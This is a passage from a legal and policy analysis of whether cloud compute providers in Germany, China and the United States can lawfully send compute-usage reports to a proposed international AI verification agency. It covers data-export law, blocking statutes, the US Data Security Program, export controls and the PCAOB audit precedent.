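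| Emergency response, and a way for individuals to protect their rights | It would need a complaints procedure open to people in China |

Immunity is less of an obstacle in China than in the EU. Article 9 requires the parties to agree on how they will resolve disputes, but it does not require a Chinese court, so binding arbitration of the kind the EPO offers might be enough. The measures also accept documents other than contracts if they have legal effect. The CAC would still have to be satisfied that the agency's promises would have practical effect, and it could reasonably question whether winning an arbitration would help a Chinese company after a list of its customers had leaked.

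If the agency broke its promises, the CAC could also order Chinese providers to stop reporting, without having to sue anyone. That would protect future reports, though not the ones already abroad.

Another difficulty is that Article 9 describes a document between the provider and the recipient, whereas states would negotiate the agency's treaty. The agency could solve this by signing a short standard agreement with each Chinese provider, with the main commitments taken from the treaty. If the agency refused to sign anything with private companies, much as the UN has resisted European data-protection clauses, the provider's application would be incomplete.

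### Thresholds for personal information

If the form contains no important data, the provider has to consider only the personal information in Part A under the export rules. Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which appears in Chinese and English in China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021), gives three main routes for exporting it. They are a security assessment, certification by a specialised institution, and a standard contract drawn up by the CAC. The 2024 rules determine which route a provider needs, and exempt small exports from all three. For a provider that does not operate critical infrastructure, the thresholds are:

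| Exported since 1 January | What the provider needs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information of fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three routes |
| Ordinary personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information of fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal information of 1 million people or more, or sensitive information of 10,000 or more | Security assessment |

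The specimen's 200 Chinese forms contain at most 1,000 names a year, which is 1% of the lowest threshold, 100,000 people. Each provider counts only its own exports, so one that files 50 forms a year exports at most 250 names in them and would have to file 20,000 to reach the threshold. But the company's other exports count towards the total, and a large cloud company may already be sending customer data abroad.

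Even below the threshold, the provider must assess the effect on the people concerned and tell them who will receive their data. Article 39 also requires their separate consent, meaning consent to this particular export. Getting consent from four beneficial owners could be difficult, especially if one of them wanted to conceal a training run.

A Chinese reporting statute would probably solve this problem. Article 13 allows a company to process personal information without consent when necessary to perform a statutory duty. A State Council regulation in force since January 2025 also permits exports of personal information that are necessary for statutory duties (English translation in Sabio, 2024, *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*). The lawyers Gong, Dong and Xia interpret this as covering only duties under Chinese law (*An In-depth Analysis of China's Network Data Security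 Regime Part III*). As in the EU, then, a rule adopted by the agency alone would not help the provider.

### Sensitive information and critical infrastructure

The exemption for fewer than 100,000 people does not cover sensitive personal information. Article 28 of the Personal Information Protection Law defines this as information that could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property if leaked or misused. The article lists financial accounts, biometric data and whereabouts among its examples.

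The specimen form contains little sensitive personal information when the customer is a company. But a payment reference that reveals an individual's bank account would probably be sensitive, and so would a scan of the contact's face if the provider attached it as proof of identity. A login address that shows where somebody has been is less certain. Even one person's bank account would move the provider from the first row of the table to the second, where it needs a standard contract or certification. The agency would find the standard contract hard to sign, because the recipient must accept Chinese law and supervision by Chinese regulators. It would be much easier for the provider to leave out the account number than to rely on that contract.

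The rules are stricter for a provider designated as an operator of critical information infrastructure. The authorities could designate a large cloud company, because Article 33 of the Cybersecurity Law includes public telecommunications and information services among the sectors that may contain such infrastructure. A designated company cannot use the exemption for exporting a small number of people's data. If its form included just one contact's email address, it would ordinarily need a full security assessment, even if Part B were general data.

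Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law requires the operator to keep personal information and important data in China and to pass an assessment before exporting them. Older guides cite this duty as Article 37, its number before 1 January 2026. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the amended law, gives the new numbering. The amended law no longer sets its own fines for breaking this rule. Article 71 refers instead to other laws, in practice the Data Security Law for important data and the Personal Information Protection Law for names. Under the latter, a serious violation can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

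Article 39 applies unless another law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The State Council's regulation is such a regulation, and its exception for statutory duties does not exclude operators of critical infrastructure. If China passed a statute requiring the reports, even a cloud company designated as such an operator could therefore argue that it needed no assessment to export the names, though it would still need one to export important data.

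### The blocking provisions

Article 36 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), in the National People's Congress' English version, has two sentences. Under the first, the competent Chinese authorities handle requests for data from foreign judicial and law-enforcement bodies according to Chinese law and China's treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The second bans providing data stored in China to those bodies without approval.

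Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal information. Its English translation covers every "organization or individual", but the Chinese text covers only personal information processors (个人信息处理者), which correspond to the GDPR's controllers, not its processors. A compute provider is a personal information processor for its customer records, so the difference hardly matters here.

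Geopolitechs gives institutional customers' transaction flows as an example of general data that can leave China without restriction. A provider's record of what a company rented is similar, but Article 36 would still apply if the provider sent it to a foreign prosecutor.

It is less clear whether a provider that volunteers its data needs approval, but it seems safer to assume that it does. The ban itself does not mention requests, and a foreign authority could easily get round a rule limited to requests by inviting companies to come forward. The ban could still be read as covering only answers to requests, because the sentence before it is about requests. Even that reading would seem to cover reports made under a standing duty, since such a duty is a kind of request made once and in advance.

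A company that breaks Article 36 receives a warning and may be fined 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine is 1 million to 5 million yuan, and the company can also lose its licence. The managers responsible can be fined up to 500,000 yuan each. Neither article names the approving authority or sets a procedure or time limit, so this approval is harder to plan for than the CAC's assessment.

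### Whether the agency is a foreign law-enforcement body

Neither law defines a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body, so an agency that China had helped to create could argue that it was not foreign. Article 41 uses the word 外国, which means a foreign country. Article 12 of the same law, on cooperation over data protection, lists international organisations (国际组织) separately from countries and regions, so the drafters evidently could have included them in Article 41 but did not. The GDPR's blocking provision supports a similar argument, because it mentions only third countries.

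The agency could add that it enforces nothing. If it only received and compared reports, national governments would decide whether to fine a developer or stop a training run.

The opposing argument is that the blocking provisions should cover an international agency, because their purpose is to keep foreign authorities from collecting evidence in China without the government's knowledge. If the agency were exempt, several governments could use a joint office to obtain what none of them could lawfully demand alone. The Chinese term for law enforcement (执法) is also broad, and commonly includes regulators that check whether companies follow the rules. An agency that compared reports to catch undeclared training runs would be doing something close to regulatory enforcement, especially if its findings reached American export-control officials.

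The wording seems to favour leaving the agency outside both provisions if China had joined it and it had no power to punish anyone. If China had not joined, or if the agency could order inspections and shut down training runs, the authorities would have good reason to treat it as a foreign enforcement body. A sensible provider would ask its ministry for a written answer before sending the report, because it could lose its licence if it relied on the wrong reading.

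### What a treaty could change

Both blocking provisions mention treaties only in the sentence about how the Chinese authorities handle requests. The sentence that binds companies has no exception for treaties. Even if a treaty obliged the authorities to approve compute reports, a provider that sent a report before receiving approval would still break the law. To avoid this, the treaty itself would have to give standing approval.

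The law is more flexible about exporting personal information. Article 38 lets companies follow the export conditions in a treaty that China has joined, and the State Council's regulation repeats this. Gong and colleagues give the example of judicial assistance under the Hague Evidence Convention. A treaty on compute reports could therefore set its own conditions for sending the contact's and owners' names, and providers could follow those instead of using the CAC's standard contract.

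There is no matching treaty provision for important data, which must undergo a security assessment under Article 37 of the regulation. Other laws and administrative regulations take precedence over the 2022 measures, so China could exempt compute reports by passing one when it joined the agency. Otherwise, Part B might still have to go through the CAC even after China had ratified the treaty.

### How American audit inspectors gained access

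China has already let a foreign regulator see records that it had long withheld. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American body, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. Its inspectors read the audit working papers, in which the auditors record the evidence for their conclusions. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022), the board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for more than a decade it could not do so fully in mainland China and Hong Kong.

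Chinese officials objected that the papers might contain state secrets and that foreign inspections infringed China's sovereignty. Since March 2020, Article 177 of China's Securities Law has also barred foreign securities regulators from investigating directly in China, and barred companies and individuals from giving documents about securities business to anyone abroad without approval.

The United States responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which barred a company from trading on US markets if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor fully for three years in a row. In 2021, the PCAOB made its first findings under the Act that it could not fully inspect auditors in China. About 200 companies based in China risked losing their American listings, according to the National Law Review (2022).

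On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the China Securities Regulatory Commission and China's Ministry of Finance. China accepted three terms that it had resisted:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors see complete working papers, with nothing blacked out, and can keep information they need.
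- They can interview and take testimony from everyone who worked on the audit.

The Americans also made concessions, although the PCAOB's fact sheet gives them little attention. The two sides never published the protocol, but the Chinese regulator's summary emphasised that the inspectors would receive the papers through Chinese regulators and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. The PCAOB also agreed to view some sensitive material, such as personal details, without taking copies.

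More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, from September to November 2022. They examined eight audits, four by the mainland firm KPMG Huazhen and four by PwC in Hong Kong. In December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its 2021 findings, which ended the immediate threat to the companies' listings. That month Congress also shortened the Act's three-year period to two years. The PCAOB published its inspection reports in May 2023. It found that the auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in all four of KPMG Huazhen's audits and three of PwC's.

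The arrangement still works but remains politically fragile. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, made his first visit to China. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a vice minister of finance. Washington was viewing the agreement more critically at the time. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side insisted it would not lower its standards, and that continued full access remained the key to cooperation.

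### From audit papers to compute reports

The PCAOB is much more clearly a foreign enforcement body than the proposed agency would be, since it can fine audit firms and bar them from auditing companies listed in the United States. Yet China gave it continuing access through an agreement between regulators, without repealing any blocking provision. The Chinese authorities can evidently approve a whole programme of disclosure when the government wants it. Sending compute reports through Chinese officials, as is done with the audit papers, could also be useful because the authorities would see everything that leaves the country.

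The inspectors need far less data than the agency would, though. They examined eight audits in their first year, mostly by reading papers in a room, whereas the agency would receive all 200 Chinese forms, keep them abroad and be able to add them up. A year of compute reports would also be much more sensitive than audit papers, because it would describe the country's current AI capacity rather than a company's past accounts.

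China also had a strong reason to give way in 2022, because some of its largest companies stood to lose access to American investors. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would create similar pressure by denying advanced chips to countries outside the system. But the United States already restricts sales of those chips to China, so the threat would be weaker unless joining the agency let China buy some of them again.

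## Checking a report against US limits on sensitive data

An American provider can send most business records abroad without asking permission. The United States has no general law on exporting personal data like the GDPR's Chapter V, and no counterpart to the CAC's security assessment. The main obstacle is the Data Security Program, which took effect on 8 April 2025. *Data Security*, the Department of Justice's official page on the programme, calls the rules "effectively export controls", but they are much narrower than China's.

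Replying to a commenter who accused it of copying Chinese law because both use numerical thresholds, the Department of Justice (2025) said that its final rule allows data exports except for certain commercial deals involving sensitive data, whereas Chinese law restricts exports unless they are small or exempt. The American rules therefore restrict the export of a compute report only if several features are all present.

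### The questions in order

The programme regulates a transfer to a hostile country only if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Does the data belong to a listed category of sensitive personal data, or is it government-related data?
2. If it is sensitive personal data, does the volume exceed the "bulk" threshold? Government-related data has no threshold.
3. Is the deal data brokerage, or a vendor, employment or investment agreement?
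4. Could a country of concern or a covered person gain access to the data?

Data brokerage that meets these conditions is prohibited. The other three types of deal can usually go ahead if the American party follows federal security requirements, which include encrypting or masking the data.

The six countries of concern are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. On 15 July 2026, the index of *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* in the online federal code (eCFR) still listed a definition for each. Covered persons are people and organisations with certain ties to these countries.

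A provider breaks the main prohibitions only if it acts knowingly, meaning that it knew or reasonably should have known the relevant facts. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which authorizes the rules.

### Categories and thresholds

| Category | Bulk threshold | In the specimen form? |
|---|---|---|
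| Human genomic data | More than 100 people | No |
| Other "omic" data, such as large-scale protein data | More than 1,000 people | No |
| Biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 people | Only if the provider attaches something like a face scan |
| Precise geolocation, to within 1,000 metres | More than 1,000 devices | No |
| Personal health data | More than 10,000 people | No |
| Personal financial data | More than 10,000 people | Only if the payment reference concerns an individual |
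| Covered personal identifiers | More than 100,000 people | Yes, if the form links names to login IP addresses |

Only "US persons" count towards these figures, which includes American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they are, and anyone in the United States. If the customer's beneficial owners are Germans living in Berlin, they do not count, even though an American provider holds their details.

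The provider adds up everything it has sent to the same foreign recipient over the previous 12 months. When a dataset mixes categories, the lowest relevant threshold applies. Bulk data stays regulated even if the provider has anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted it. On this point US law is stricter than EU law after *EDPS v SRB*.

All the categories exclude data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets. Part B therefore falls outside the programme when the customer is a company. The number of chips and the location of the data centre, which could be important data under Chinese law, make no difference under the US programme.

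### Names, emails, IP addresses and payment references

The rules list eight kinds of identifier, including contact data, network addresses, account usernames, financial account numbers and government identity numbers. One of these on its own does not count as a covered personal identifier, but two linked together usually do. Contact data linked only to other contact data is an exception.

| What the form links together | Covered personal identifiers? |
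|---|---|
| Contact's name, email and phone | No, since all three are contact data |
| Login IP addresses with no names | No |
| Contact's name, email and login IP address | Yes |
| Contact's name and account username | Yes |
| Contact's name and personal bank account number | Yes, and the account number is also personal financial data |
| Contact's name and an invoice number | Probably not |

A company's bank account number is harder to classify. Full financial account numbers are on the list of identifiers, but this number relates to the company, not to its contact person. A provider could avoid the question by giving an invoice number instead.

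Putting the names and IP addresses in separate files would not necessarily keep them from being linked. In one of the department's examples, a company sends a spreadsheet of names and a spreadsheet of device addresses to two related recipients. The data are still linked if the same employee number appears in both spreadsheets.

The threshold for covered personal identifiers is set at the same number of people as China's lowest threshold for personal information, so the names in the specimen again come to at most 1% of that number. As in China, each provider counts only its own transfers.

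The Department of Justice recognised that small transfers from many companies can add up. In its example, 50 companies each give the same recipient genomic data on 99 people, so the recipient gets data on nearly 5,000. The Department responded by keeping the thresholds low rather than adding different companies' transfers together. The international agency's ability to combine reports therefore doesn't affect an American provider's count, although it could change a report's grade in China.

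### Handing over the whole customer file

The agency might not want to rely on providers to decide which runs are reportable. To detect a customer who had split a large run among several accounts, the agency could look for matching names and addresses itself, but it would need the provider's entire customer file.

Suppose the file gives the names, emails and recent login IP addresses of 2 million customers in the United States. That is 20 times the threshold of 100,000 people for covered personal identifiers. A smaller provider's file on 60,000 customers would stay below that threshold, but it would exceed the lower one for financial data if it included the personal card details of 15,000 of them.

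If the file instead contains only names, emails and phone numbers, it would normally fall outside the programme, even if it lists 2 million customers, because these are all contact data. Such a list could interest a foreign intelligence service, and the rule is about espionage, but the department was mainly concerned about identifiers that let someone connect one dataset to another, such as an advertising code that links a phone to a government employee's home.

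### Runs that a federal agency rents

Government-related data has no volume threshold, so a single form can contain it. One kind is precise geolocation data for places on an official list, mostly military sites. The other is sensitive personal data that a party to the deal "markets" as linked to former senior officials, or to people who are federal employees or contractors or were within the past two years.

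Suppose the US Department of Energy rents the specimen's 50,000 chips, and the form names the department's project manager and gives her email address and login IP addresses. Her details are covered personal identifiers. They are also government-related data if the provider has marketed them as belonging to a federal employee.

A cautious provider would assume that the government-related category applies to a form that lists the Department of Energy as the customer and the manager as the contact. The Department of Justice explained that the category applies when a company has already identified and described the data as being about government personnel. In one of its examples, a company merely tells a buyer that a dataset covers the members of an organisation open only to military personnel, veterans and their families. The form comes close to that. There is still some room for doubt, because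 the word "markets" suggests a sales pitch and a compute report isn't one. The Department of Justice also said that government employees' details do not become government-related just because they appear in a dataset.

Leaving out the IP addresses might not be enough. Her name and email would then be contact data, which the rules normally exclude. But in another example, a company describes a list of home addresses as belonging to military officers in one county. The department treats the addresses as covered personal identifiers because of that description, even though the list contains nothing else.

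The data centre's location is less of a problem, even if it is on a listed military base. Geolocation data is covered only if it relates to an individual, and the department said a company tracking packages or equipment is not covered unless it connects their location to the person handling them. A data centre's address is similar. If the training run were classified, however, secrecy law would apply separately.

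### Whether a compulsory report is a regulated deal

Data brokerage means selling data, licensing access to it or making a "similar commercial transaction", where the recipient did not collect the data directly from the people concerned. The term covers any company that sells its own customers' data, not only professional data brokers. But the deal must involve payment or something else of value.

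In one of the department's examples, an American researcher shares genetic data with a colleague in a country of concern while they write a paper together. The rules do not apply because no money is exchanged. In another, a university in a country of concern gives the researcher a grant and requires the underlying data in return, so the transfer counts as data brokerage, which the rules cover.

If the law requires a provider to file a compute report and nobody pays the provider for it, the report looks more like the first example. It is not an employment or investment agreement, and it is a vendor agreement only if the provider is selling the agency a service. On this reading, the programme would not regulate the report even if it included the whole customer file.

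A separate exemption for medicines, section 202.510, makes this less certain. It lets American drug companies send coded patient data to regulators in countries of concern when they need approval to sell a drug there. There would be little need for this exemption if a compulsory filing with a regulator were never a regulated deal. The department may have included it only as a precaution, or because drug companies often pay local agents to make the filing. But it may also have counted permission to sell a product as something of value.

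The same question would arise under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which makes access to advanced chips depend on a country's reporting regime. A provider could argue that it receives nothing for a particular report and is only obeying the law. That argument seems the better one, but it would be weaker if the agency gave chips directly to companies that reported, or paid them for each report. Repaying a provider's costs would also create an avoidable risk.

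### Chinese staff and Chinese membership

If a report did count as a regulated deal, the provider would have to consider who could read it. A foreign organisation is a covered person if it is organised under the law of a country of concern, if its principal place of business is in one, or if countries of concern or covered persons own at least 50% of it. An agency created by treaty has no shareholders and would not normally be organised under one country's law, so China's membership would not make it a covered person. A headquarters in Shanghai or Hong Kong probably would.

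For individuals, residence and employer matter more than nationality:

| Member of the agency's staff | Covered person? |
|---|---|
| Chinese citizen who lives in Vienna and works only for the agency | No |
| Chinese official in Vienna who remains employed by a ministry in Beijing | Yes |
| Agency employee of any foreign nationality who lives mainly in Shanghai | Yes |
| Chinese citizen who works at an office in New York | No, since anyone in the United States is a US person |

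The Attorney General can also designate anyone, including the agency itself, as a covered person if they are likely to come under the direction of a country of concern. A future administration that disliked the agency could therefore designate it without amending the rules.

If the agency had covered persons on its staff, an American provider's report to it would not automatically be unlawful. In one of the department's examples, an American company stores genetic data with a foreign cloud provider that is not a covered person. The cloud provider then hires database managers who are covered persons because they live in a country of concern. The rules don't regulate the storage contract, because the cloud provider is not a covered person, or the employment contracts, because both parties are foreign. The result would be different if the American company had directed the hiring or arranged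 the deals to evade the rules.

China's rights as a member are a bigger problem than Chinese nationals on the agency's staff. If the treaty entitled every member government to read named reports, a provider would know when it sent one that a country of concern would have access. The provider could hardly claim that the agency had later decided independently to give that access. The legal question would be easier to answer if only the agency's staff could see the names, which depends on the treaty's storage and staffing rules. Other countries of concern, such as Russia, would raise the same problem if they joined.

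### Sending data to other foreign recipients

The programme also limits data brokerage with foreigners who are not covered persons. Under section 202.302, an American company that sells bulk or government-related data to, for example, a European business must do two things:

- It must include a term in the contract that bars the buyer from passing the same data to a country of concern or covered person through data brokerage.
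- It must report any known or suspected breach of that term to the Justice Department within 14 days.

The Department of Justice refused to make exceptions for minor or accidental breaches, because even an honest mistake could give a hostile government access to sensitive data. It suggested that companies might periodically review whether their buyers were complying, but did not require particular checks.

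These terms would rarely apply to compute reports, since an unpaid report is probably not data brokerage. If the agency paid for a customer file, however, the provider would need a contract with the agency. The agency might refuse to sign one, as UN bodies have refused to sign European data-protection clauses.

The required term bars only onward data brokerage, so an agency that gave the file to the Chinese government for free might not break its contract. A provider that expected the agency to do this could still be liable for evading the rules, so it would need to negotiate a broader term.

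### Official business of the US government

Section 202.504 exempts data transactions that are part of the US government's official business or any department's authorised activities. It also exempts transactions under a grant, contract or other agreement with the government. If the Commerce Department collected compute reports and lawfully forwarded them to the agency, the forwarding would therefore be exempt, whatever the reports contained. The provider's report to the Commerce Department would not be a transfer to a foreign recipient.

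The department's reason was to avoid regulating the same activity twice. Federal agencies can set their own conditions on sensitive data when they award grants and contracts, so their contractors do not also need to follow these rules.

A provider that reported directly to the international agency could also rely on this exemption, but only if it did so under an agreement with the US government that covered the reporting. The department gives the example of a research institute with a federal grant. If the grant directs the institute to publish its genetic data in a database, the publication is exempt, even if private donors pay part of the cost. If the grant only pays for laboratory equipment, giving the data to a foreign laboratory is not exempt. Similarly, a cloud company that hosts a federal agency's email could not use that contract to justify sending compute reports to the international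 agency.

### Federal law and international agreements

The most useful exemption for a permanent reporting system is section 202.507. It exempts data transactions "to the extent" that federal law requires or authorises them, or that they take place under an international agreement to which the United States is a party. Either a federal reporting statute or a suitable agreement would be enough. The wording does not require the Senate to approve the agreement, although the choice between a treaty and an executive agreement raises other issues.

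The rules list 15 agreements as examples, including the constitution of the World Health Organization and several agreements with countries of concern. Among these are agreements between the United States and China on customs, criminal investigations, taxation and scientific cooperation, so the department has evidently accepted that Americans' data may go to the Chinese government for an agreed purpose. A compute treaty would not need to be added to the list, which is not exhaustive.

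One commenter worried that companies would misuse the exemption by relying on trade agreements that promise free movement of data. The Department of Justice agreed that such agreements, such as the World Trade Organization's agreement on services and the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, do not qualify. It explained that frameworks like the privacy rules coordinate national regulation and prevent countries from requiring companies to keep data within the country, but do not provide for sharing data between the United States and a country of concern.

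A compute treaty would therefore have to provide for the reports specifically, since a general promise not to obstruct data flows would not be enough. The words "to the extent" also mean that a provider could not add material the treaty does not provide for. If the treaty required the contact's name and email, for instance, the exemption would not cover her home address or card details.

Another commenter wanted to exempt anything that "facilitates" compliance with federal law, because some banks go further than the law requires. The department declined, saying the commenter had not identified any transactions that needed the change.

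The exemption for international agreements would not help if the United States stayed out of the treaty. An American company's subsidiary set up under German law might still have to report to the agency because Germany had joined. The subsidiary counts as a foreign person, so the programme would not normally restrict its reports. The programme could apply, however, if managers at the American parent directed a transfer that the parent could not lawfully make itself.

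### Licences and advisory opinions

If no exemption applies, a provider can ask the Justice Department for a specific licence. The application must describe the types and volumes of data, the parties, the method of transfer and the intended use. The department aims to reply within 45 days of receiving a complete application, but it needs the agreement of the Departments of State, Commerce and Homeland Security. The Justice Department estimated that it would receive only 15 to 25 applications a year.

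A specific licence covers only the parties and data it names. A general licence, which authorises a whole class of transactions, would suit the agency better because every American provider could use it. It would be a reasonable temporary measure while Congress considered a reporting statute, but the department can change or withdraw either kind of licence at any time.

Providers can also ask the department for an advisory opinion on how it intends to enforce the rules. The request must concern an actual transaction between named parties, so a provider could not use this procedure to settle the uncertainty about compulsory reports before the agency existed.

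### The 2024 data-broker statute

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFA) bars data brokers from making Americans' sensitive data available to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to organisations they control. It has no volume threshold, so it applies even to one person's record. An organisation can count as controlled if people or companies from one of these countries own at least 20% of it. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the Act.

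PADFA probably does not apply to an ordinary compute provider. The Act covers data brokers, and a company is a data broker only if it makes data available for something of value and did not collect the data directly from the people concerned. The Act also excludes companies whose product or service is something other than the sensitive data, and a company that rents out chips fits this exclusion well. Most of the specimen's Part A is not sensitive data under the Act, although financial account numbers and login credentials are.

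The result could be different for a company that runs both a data centre and a business selling information about consumers. Once a company is a data broker, the Act bars it from disclosing sensitive data to those countries even if it receives no payment.

### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects records held by companies that offer communications, storage or computer processing to the public. It covers ordinary cloud providers, but it may not cover a company that leases an entire data centre to one customer, because that company is arguably not serving the public.

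The Act distinguishes the contents of customers' files from records about the customers. A provider generally cannot give the contents to anyone without the customer's consent or another legal exception. The specimen form includes no contents, since it describes the account and how the customer used the chips. A copy of the training data or the finished model would count as contents if the agency asked for it.

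The Act lets a provider give records to anyone except a "governmental entity", which it defines as a department or agency of the United States, a state or a local government. An international agency is none of these. Under the Act, an American provider can therefore voluntarily send Part A and Part B to a body in Vienna, but it generally needs legal process, consent or another exception before it gives the same form to the Commerce Department.

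One argument against reading the definition so literally is that Congress added an exception in 2018 that lets providers give records to a foreign government in response to an order under a qualifying agreement with the United States. This exception would be unnecessary if providers were already free to give such records to foreign governments. But the definition is clear, and the 2018 amendment did not change it. The argument is also weaker for an international organisation, which is not a foreign government.

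The Act therefore hinders reporting within the United States more than reporting abroad. Congress could solve this by stating in a reporting statute that providers may give the records to the federal regulator.

### Export controls and the technical details in Part B

The Data Security Program does not cover Part B, so any limits on that part's technical content are more likely to come from export controls. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations define technology as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing, using or maintaining an item.

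The specimen's technical fields do not seem to meet this definition. Knowing that a customer used 50,000 chips for 90 days does not help anyone design such a chip or keep one running. The workload type and estimated operations also describe what the customer did without explaining how to do it.

A form that required more detail could contain controlled technology. The estimate of operations depends on utilisation, so an agency that doubted a provider's figure might ask how the chips were connected, cooled and configured. Detailed answers could help a foreign engineer build or operate a similar system. The provider might then need a licence, depending on the exact information, the chips and the destination.

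The November 2026 rule on advanced computing makes the agency's location more important. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule added licence requirements for covered chips and related software and technology sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that these items would be diverted. It excludes certain recipients headquartered in the United States, but an agency based in Singapore could not use that exclusion.

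The nationality of the agency's staff also matters more under export control than under the Data Security Program. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it to that person's country, even if the person lives elsewhere. A Chinese engineer in Vienna might therefore be unable to read a detailed technical annex without a licence, even if the engineer is not a covered person under the Program.

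The regulations already contain a licence exception for certain exports to the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear safeguards. The Commerce Department could write a similar one for the compute agency, limited to the information its inspectors need.

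## Changing the report or its route so that fewer rules apply

When a provider sends the full specimen form straight to the agency, the GDPR applies mainly because of Part A, and China's export rules apply mainly because of Part B. American law adds little. Leaving out some fields, or sending the form by another route, would avoid some of these rules, but the agency would usually lose something it wants to check.

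For simplicity, we assume that each country has a law requiring its providers to report, but that no treaty on compute reports is in force. In Germany, the reporting law would be the lawful basis for disclosing the names and would settle most trade-secret claims. We also assume that the customer is an ordinary company and that the Chinese run takes place at an important facility, so Part B is important data in China.

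### Sending only Part B

Without Part A, the German provider no longer needs a GDPR ground for transfer, because the rest of the form describes a company's use of chips. However, the stated purpose can still identify one researcher. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from July, would treat a whole dataset as personal data if it mixes personal and anonymous records and the holder does not handle them separately. A provider that files 50 forms in one batch might therefore have to remove the form about a professor's sea-ice model, or describe her project only as "scientific computing".

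A Chinese provider gains much less. The rules on personal information no longer apply, but the reporting law would already have dealt with most of them. The provider still needs the CAC's approval for Part B, and perhaps separate approval under the blocking provision. Leaving out the customer's name helps mainly when the customer is a government or defence body, because that name could raise the grade of the whole form.

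In the United States, the Data Security Program no longer applies, though the specimen report was already far below its thresholds. Export controls would still matter if the agency asked for detailed technical information.

The agency can then see how large the runs are and where they take place, but not which customers they belong to. It might still guess the customer from a run as large as the specimen, but this becomes harder as runs get smaller.

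### Replacing names with codes

If the provider replaces every name with a code and keeps the key, the codes for people are still personal data for the provider, as they were for the sender in *EDPS v SRB*. The EDPB's draft confirms that such a sender keeps all its GDPR duties, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. The German provider should therefore assume that it still needs a ground for transfer.

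The codes may not be personal data for the agency if it cannot get the names. The agency could promise by contract not to identify anyone, but the draft does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, because the parties can revise or ignore the contract. The EDPB also warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive to identify people, and the agency could hardly claim to have no motive.

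Codes barely change the legal position in China, because Part B stays the same. They make no difference under the US Data Security Program.

If a provider always uses the same code for a customer, the agency can still follow that customer through the provider's reports, but it cannot recognise the customer in another provider's reports.

### Sending reports through a national authority

A German regulator could collect the forms and forward them. The provider's filing would stay within Germany, so it would not be a transfer, and the regulator would become the exporter. Unlike the provider, the regulator could use a treaty or administrative arrangement under Article 46, because these require a public body on each side. It would still need to conclude one with the agency. The EDPB also requires the exporting authority to judge whether people's data would be properly protected in practice, with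 the recipient's help if necessary. A regulator is better placed than a cloud company to ask how the agency would handle a request from the Chinese or US government.

If the Chinese authority that can give approval under the blocking provision forwards the file itself, that decision would presumably count as approval. But the telecoms ministry might not be that authority, and might need another body's agreement. It is also unclear whether a ministry would need a CAC assessment, because the rules describe the assessment as something companies apply for. In practice, the ministry would be very unlikely to send such a file without consulting the CAC, especially since combining the forms could raise their grade.

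American law becomes slightly harder to satisfy on this route, because the reporting law would have to lift the Stored Communications Act's limits on giving records to the Commerce Department. The department could then forward the reports as official business.

The main drawback is that each government controls what the agency sees. A ministry could withhold a form, or delete the site or lower the number of chips listed on it, and the agency might have nothing to check it against. The American audit inspectors did get complete papers through Chinese regulators, but they could also question the auditors, whereas the agency would have only the forms.

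Other evidence could expose some omissions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparing a country's imports of advanced chips with the needs of the facilities it has declared. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mandatory reporting with intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. These methods seem better at finding an undeclared data centre than at catching one altered figure from a known site.

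*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different route for American providers with customers in allied countries. The provider would report to the customer's home government, which would share some information with the US government. If every provider did this, one government would receive all the reports on a customer and could add them up. However, a Chinese provider with a German customer would have to send data directly to the German government, which is much more clearly a foreign authority than the agency is. The home government may also be the one most inclined to protect the customer.

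### Keeping reports at home and answering questions

The provider could keep its reports and answer the agency's questions about them, but giving the agency's staff a login would still be a transfer under the GDPR. According to JD Supra, the EDPB's guidance, read literally, treats creating an account or accepting an access request as disclosure, even before anyone looks at the data.

An answer to a specific question can contain much less than a report. Suppose the agency asks whether a particular company used more than 10²⁵ operations between January and March, and the provider replies "yes". The answer contains no personal data, so the German provider needs no ground for transfer. If the agency then asks who owns the company, the transfer rules apply again because the answer contains names, although the public-interest exception is easier to use for a single, specific request. An American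 provider can answer either question freely.

In China, a "yes" answer is less likely than a chip count to be classed as important data, though enough answers together would reveal the same information. But the agency would be asking a Chinese company for information about a suspect, which looks more like law enforcement than receiving routine forms does. If the authorities treated the agency as a foreign law-enforcement body, the provider would need their approval for every answer unless they gave standing permission.

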